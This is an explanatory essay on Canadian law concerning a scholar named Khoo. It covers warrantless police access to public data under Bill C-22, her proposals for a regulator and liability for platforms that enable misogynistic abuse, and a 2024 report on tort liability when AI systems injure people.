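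Clearview won part of its case in Alberta in May 2025. The judge found that the province's narrow exception for publicly available information violated freedom of expression, because the consent rule would apply to ordinary search engines as well as Clearview. But the judge also held that the commissioner had reasonably rejected the company's purpose for collecting the images. The ruling concerned what private companies may collect, and did not decide when police need a warrant.

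### Public information and Bill C-22

That question reached Parliament in 2026 with Bill C-22, a federal bill on police and intelligence access to data. Khoo, Robertson and Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association wrote *(Un)forced Errors* that June and submitted it to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. They objected strongly to two rules.

Under one rule in the bill, police would need no warrant to "receive, obtain and act on any information that is available to the public". Khoo and colleagues consider the rule either pointless, because police can already collect public information in which nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy, or unconstitutional, because the Charter generally requires a warrant for the rest. In *R v Jarvis* (2019), the Supreme Court held that being in a public or semi-public place does not automatically end a person's expectation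 of privacy, so public availability is only one factor for a judge to weigh. They argue that the bill would make it the only factor.

Anyone could see the photographs Clearview copied, but the commissioners found that it had collected them illegally. If its database counts as "available to the public", police could search it without a warrant and benefit from the company's breach of the law. Khoo and colleagues fear the rule would also cover leaked records and data sold by brokers, so police could buy what they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. They wanted Parliament to delete the rule or, failing that, to exclude from it unlawfully collected or disclosed information, commercially available information and anything in which a person reasonably expects privacy. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, also asked for a narrow definition, and for police to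 keep records of the public information they use.

The second rule would let police receive information without a warrant if someone provides it voluntarily and without being asked. Khoo and colleagues reply that consent must be informed as well as voluntary, and must come from the person whose privacy is at stake. In *R v Cole* (2012), a school gave police a teacher's work computer, and the Supreme Court held that the employer could not consent to a search on the teacher's behalf. A surveillance company has an even weaker claim to consent for the strangers in its database. Yet it could offer police a free trial, as Clearview did in Toronto, and present the results as volunteered information.

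The government says the rules change nothing. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026) say they give police "certainty" that they can continue existing practices. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-22* (2026), its official statement on how the bill affects Charter rights, says the new powers to demand data are not meant to displace what police can already do. It argues that people "usually" have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public information, and that the Charter does not apply when victims, witnesses or others volunteer information they lawfully possess.

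"Usually" allows for exceptions, and "lawfully" should rule out a database like Clearview's, but neither word appears in the rules that Khoo and colleagues quote from the bill as introduced. If the government intends only to preserve existing law, it loses little by writing those limits into the text. Courts could still apply the Charter to a search that relied on the new wording, so Khoo and colleagues may overstate how much protection would disappear. The more immediate danger is that police would treat the wording as permission until someone they had charged won a challenge.

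The bill would also let the government require electronic services to keep metadata about all their users. The limit was one year in the bill as introduced and is half a year in the version that *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) discusses. Khoo and colleagues call this requirement unconstitutional because it is indiscriminate. They also warn that the bill would make it easier for foreign police to obtain Canadians' data, and ask the government to disclose whether it is preparing for data-sharing treaties, including one with the United States.

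The House passed Bill C-22 on 18 June 2026. The summary of that version still includes both rules, though it refers to "certain" volunteered information (Parliament of Canada, 2026, *Bill C-22*). In November a Senate committee adopted 11 amendments. One of them requires the obligations the government places on service providers to be necessary and proportionate (Geist, 2026, *Doubling Down on Metadata*). It does not apply that test to what police do with public or volunteered information. On 3 December the full Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 and sent it back to the House, which has to decide whether to accept the changes (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*).

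## Who does Khoo think should answer for harm done by platforms and AI systems?

Khoo thinks online platforms should answer mainly to a specialised public regulator for the abuse their design helps to spread, and that the owner of a site built for abuse should be liable in court. She made this case in *Deplatforming Misogyny* (2021), a report for the gender equality charity LEAF. She is its sole author, though LEAF staff contributed revisions, so it is good evidence of her own views. The main source on injuries caused by AI systems is a 2024 report by a committee Khoo sat on, and its conclusions are the committee's.

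### How platform design feeds abuse

Khoo writes about gender-based abuse that depends on technology, including threats, stalking, publishing someone's home address and sharing intimate images without consent. Much of this is already a crime or grounds for a lawsuit, but some of it is neither. If a thousand people each send a woman one or two hostile messages, perhaps none of them has done enough to be sued, yet together they can drive her offline. Khoo thinks platforms are best placed to deal with this kind of harm.

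She also thinks platforms help to cause the harm. Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, and their algorithms treat likes, shares and viewing time as signs of what a user wants. Someone who watches misogynistic videos gets more of them, and posts that provoke a reaction rise in the rankings. Attackers exploit this by liking a stolen intimate photograph until the algorithm spreads it, or by reporting a woman's account in large numbers until the platform suspends it.

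Much of the evidence comes from press reports about internal company documents. In a 2016 presentation, Facebook staff attributed 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools. Its researchers later proposed limiting the reach of "hyperactive" users, who produced much of the problematic content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, reportedly approved the plan only after demanding an 80 per cent cut in its impact. So Facebook staff knew that their software was leading people to extremist groups. But the 64 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people would have found those groups anyway, and it doesn't cover abuse of women. Khoo's account of the mechanism is plausible, but she has no measure of how much abuse it adds.

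### A regulator, and liability for the worst sites

Under Canadian law, a platform could already be liable for a user's defamatory post if it knew about the post and did nothing, and for copyright infringement it had "enabled". No law specifically made platforms liable for gender-based abuse. Khoo told National Magazine, in *Deplatforming misogyny*, that platforms "play enough of a role" in the problem to justify some accountability or liability.

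The most important of Khoo's 14 recommendations to the federal government is to create a regulator that would deal only with technology-facilitated abuse of women and other marginalised groups. Victims could go straight to it without using the platform's complaints process. It could order platforms to act, and those that disobeyed would face financial penalties. It would spend at least as much on research and training as on enforcement. It could not involve the police without the victim's informed consent, because many of the people most exposed to abuse also have reason to fear the police.

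Khoo wants a right to have intimate images and other clearly defined material removed immediately, without a court order. Strangers could copy a picture many times before a judge ruled.

Khoo would be toughest on "purpose-built" platforms, such as sites dedicated to sharing intimate images without consent. She bases her approach on the "enabler" rule in the Copyright Act, under which a court considers, among other things, how the owner promoted a service, what else people use it for and whether it would be viable without copyright infringement. Under her version, the owner of such a site could be liable for the same offence as the person who uploaded the image.

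She also suggests a new kind of liability for cases in which no single user has broken the law but users' posts together do systemic harm. It would cover the thousand hostile messages, at least on a site that exists for such attacks. This is her most contestable idea, because a company could be liable for hosting posts that were each lawful.

Khoo blames the harm done by general platforms such as Facebook on ranking and the business model, but her recommendations for them mostly concern complaints, removal, independent audits and annual transparency reports. She does suggest that human rights law or product liability (the law on defective goods) might apply to a platform's design choices, but many of the laws she lists had not yet been tested in court in that way.

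### Would platforms remove too much?

Khoo largely accepts the usual objection that platforms will protect themselves by deleting lawful speech. She writes that this will "most likely" happen under a law that rewards removal and gives platforms no incentive to keep legitimate posts up. Suppose a platform receives complaints about 700 unlawful posts and 300 lawful ones. If leaving up an unlawful post risks a fine and deleting a lawful one carries no penalty, the cheapest policy is to delete all 1,000.

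Khoo gives real examples of this problem. When researchers sent copyright complaints about famous books that were clearly out of copyright, most platforms took the books down. The Vancouver Aquarium tried to use copyright law to get a critical documentary off the internet. Facebook suspended a Black Lives Matter activist for posting a racist email he had received.

Khoo's main safeguard is an appeal to the regulator, open to both the person who complained and the person who posted. Appeals would correct some errors but do little to change the platform's incentive to remove posts. If 30 of the 300 lawful posters appealed and won, the other 270 posts would stay down, and the platform would have lost little by its mistake as long as it obeyed the regulator.

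She also points out that platforms can stop recommending a post, turn off sharing or rank it lower without removing it, which suits material that the law could not constitutionally ban. These measures fit her diagnosis better than deletion does, because amplification is the platform's own act. But people can't easily tell when a platform has ranked their post lower, so they would find that decision harder to appeal.

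Khoo also wants a law precise enough to survive a Charter challenge, with safeguards to stop powerful people from turning it on the groups it is meant to protect. In 2015 a Nova Scotia court struck down the province's Cyber-safety Act, which covered any electronic message likely to cause "distress" or damage someone's "self-esteem". That definition was so broad that a politician could have used the Act against a critic.

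Khoo argues that equality is as fundamental a constitutional value as free expression, and that limiting abuse can protect both because abuse silences people. The Supreme Court of Canada has upheld hate speech laws on similar reasoning. But those cases mostly concerned the speaker, and Khoo accepts that courts cannot simply apply them to a company that carries someone else's words.

The most relevant practical test was Germany's 2017 law, under which large platforms can be fined if they fail to remove illegal content. Khoo reports that researchers found no mass spike in wrongful takedowns, but that the data were too poor to show whether the law had reduced hate speech. Poor data would also make wrongful removals hard to count, so the German experience is only mildly reassuring.

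### Why Khoo opposed the federal plan of 2021

Khoo soon had a real proposal to judge, which the federal government published on 29 July 2021. It covered five kinds of content: terrorist material, incitement to violence, hate speech, child sexual exploitation and intimate images shared without consent. Platforms would have had 24 hours to remove such content or face large fines. They would also have had to look for it themselves, possibly with automated systems, and report some of it to the police or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

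The Citizen Lab's *Comments on the Federal Government’s Proposed Approach to Address Harmful Content Online* (2021) urged the government to rewrite the plan "from the ground up". Khoo wrote them with Lex Gill and Christopher Parsons, according to The Logic's *Ottawa needs to ‘rewrite’ online-harms proposal ‘from the ground up’*. They argued that the plan's five categories of harmful content had little in common beyond being illegal. Recognising an intimate image shared without consent mostly means finding out whether the person in it agreed, but a post that looks like hate speech may be satire or an insult reclaimed by a minority group.

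The three authors therefore saw little sense in a single deadline. A day might be too long for an intimate image, which people can copy in minutes, and too short for a difficult judgment about hate speech. Even Germany allowed up to seven days for content that was not "manifestly unlawful". They also objected that a platform would have to monitor everyone to find such material without complaints, and that automatic reports to the police would discourage victims from seeking help.

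Khoo called for regulation in April and attacked the government's version in September, but the two positions mostly fit together. *Deplatforming Misogyny* had already warned against bundling abuse of women with terrorism and opposed automatic reporting to the police. The September comments supported fast removal of intimate images, with safeguards. They rejected a new "one-size-fits-all" regulator, but according to a footnote, the specialised body that one co-author had proposed elsewhere was meant to avoid that approach.

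Khoo's April and September positions fit together less well on hate speech. In April she suggested that enabler liability could begin with the "most clearly defined and easily identifiable" abuse, such as intimate images and speech that already counts as hate speech in law. In September she and her co-authors wrote that it was often far from obvious whether a post met the legal definition. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because under the enabler rule a court could take its time examining a whole site, whereas the government wanted a platform to judge each post within a day. Still, a judge would have to decide whether the posts were hate speech before holding the site's owner liable for them.

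### When an AI system injures someone

An autonomous system can hurt somebody without anyone having chosen the act, unlike online abuse, where a person wrote the message. In 2021 the British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body, formed a committee to work out how tort law should deal with such harm. Tort law lets people sue for wrongful harm without having a contract. The committee's members included Khoo, other lawyers, an engineering academic and a cardiologist. The institute published their conclusions in its *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024).

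Suppose a delivery robot, trained on data to steer itself, swerves onto a cycle path to avoid a crowd and knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist sues the company that made the software for detecting people, the company that built the robot and the courier company that operates it.

The court would have to know whether the cyclist must prove that someone was careless. Under strict liability, the cyclist would only have to show that the robot caused the injury. The committee rejected strict liability and kept the fault requirement, partly because it thought companies would have less incentive to improve if they had to pay no matter how careful they had been.

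That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a company that pays for every injury will buy $10,000 worth of better sensors if they would prevent $50,000 worth of injuries. The clearer difference is who pays for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, which is the company under strict liability and the cyclist under a fault rule. The committee thought a fault rule was more likely to fairly balance risk and the benefits of innovation, which is a judgment about who should bear the cost of new technology.

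What counts as fault depends on the defendant. The committee would treat the robot's builder like the manufacturer of a complex product, with a duty of care to anyone who might come into contact with the robot. It would treat the software company like the maker of a component and apply ordinary negligence rules to the courier company. The committee listed widely accepted good practices, such as independent validation, monitoring and keeping logs, but did not set a standard of care because international standards were still developing.

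The builder might argue that nobody could have foreseen the swerve. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have seen a "real risk", and that test relies on human experience of what causes what. A system that learns may do something no person would think of, so its victims could have less protection under this test than people hurt by a careless human. The committee would treat unpredictability itself as a known risk, so the builder could be liable without having foreseen this particular swerve. A judge would look at what people knew about the system, its intended uses and its predictable misuses, and ask whether the builder should have guarded against surprising movements near people.

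Proof is the hardest part for the cyclist. The cause could lie in the training data, the sensors or a missed update. The companies may treat the details as trade secrets, and even the designers may be unable to explain what the system did. Canadian courts once had a doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that suggested negligence by their very nature, but the Supreme Court has declared it obsolete. The committee would instead let a court infer that carelessness caused the harm if three conditions are met:

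- The plaintiff proves that the system's output caused the harm.
- The evidence as a whole shows neither reasonable care nor an explanation for the system's behaviour that is consistent with it.
- The system's opacity, or another of its characteristics, makes it unreasonable to expect the plaintiff to identify a particular defendant's mistake.

Video of the collision could satisfy the first condition. If the builder has no record of testing the robot near cycle paths, and nobody can explain the swerve, a judge could infer that poor testing was to blame. The courier company might avoid liability by producing logs showing that it installed every update and followed the builder's instructions. If all three companies prove that they took reasonable care, the cyclist gets no compensation.

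The committee's proposal is more modest than the reversed burden of proof that Robertson, Khoo and Song suggested in 2020 for claims of algorithmic bias. The plaintiff still has to connect the system to the harm, and the court may draw the inference but does not have to.

The committee also dealt with discrimination, which Khoo was working on at Georgetown Law for much of the same period. A lender's software might charge people more because of their postal code. If the postal code stands in for race, a borrower may have a human rights claim, but the connection could be hard to prove. If the software penalises people for something unrelated to a protected characteristic, they may have no claim, because Canadian courts do not recognise a general tort of discrimination. The committee thought this gap could be closed by expanding human rights law or creating a remedy in tort. It warned that the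 extra problems of proof could strain human rights tribunals.

### What federal legislation would add

The government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in 2022 to prevent harm before anyone had to sue. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor the results and publish a plain description of each system. The committee noted that neither AIDA nor its regulations, as then envisioned, would have given victims of discrimination compensation.

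AIDA also left out most of what Khoo had studied in policing. It excluded federal institutions, including the RCMP, and covered only AI activities in international or interprovincial trade. Companies selling software to a city's police could have had duties under it, but the police would not have had to justify using the software. In late 2023 the government proposed adding systems that help police do their work to the bill's list of high-impact systems, but the bill would still have excluded the RCMP.

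Khoo does not appear to have published a critique of AIDA before it lapsed with the rest of Bill C-27, and she did not sign an April 2024 joint letter about it. If the police wrongly arrest someone because of a bad facial match, that person can still sue them for negligent investigation, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Hill v Hamilton-Wentworth* (2007), but would face the same problems of proof as the cyclist.

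The government then consulted the public on a national AI strategy in a 2025 "National Sprint". That November, the Citizen Lab (2025) announced that researchers there, including the director, Ron Deibert, had signed an open letter rejecting the process. The signatories demanded more time, a rewritten survey and a more representative task force. The announcement names only Deibert, so it is unclear from it whether Khoo signed.

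A federal online harms bill, C-63, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced a successor, described in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. It would set up a Digital Safety Commission and, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, require social media companies to remove child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images within 24 hours. Khoo, Gill and Parsons had thought these two kinds of content were the easiest to identify, though they had worried that a day might be too long for intimate images.

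Bill C-34 would also place safety duties on companies that operate AI chatbots. Penalties could reach $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher maximums for offences. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) explains that the bill aims to prevent harm through public regulation so that parents do not have to sue after their children have been hurt. Khoo similarly wanted a regulator in 2021 because many victims of abuse cannot afford a lawsuit or do not know whom to sue.

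The House of Commons heritage committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill in early December 2026. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) focused on the bill's ban on social media for people under 16, the many questions it leaves to later regulations, and the risk of censorship in dealing with online hate.
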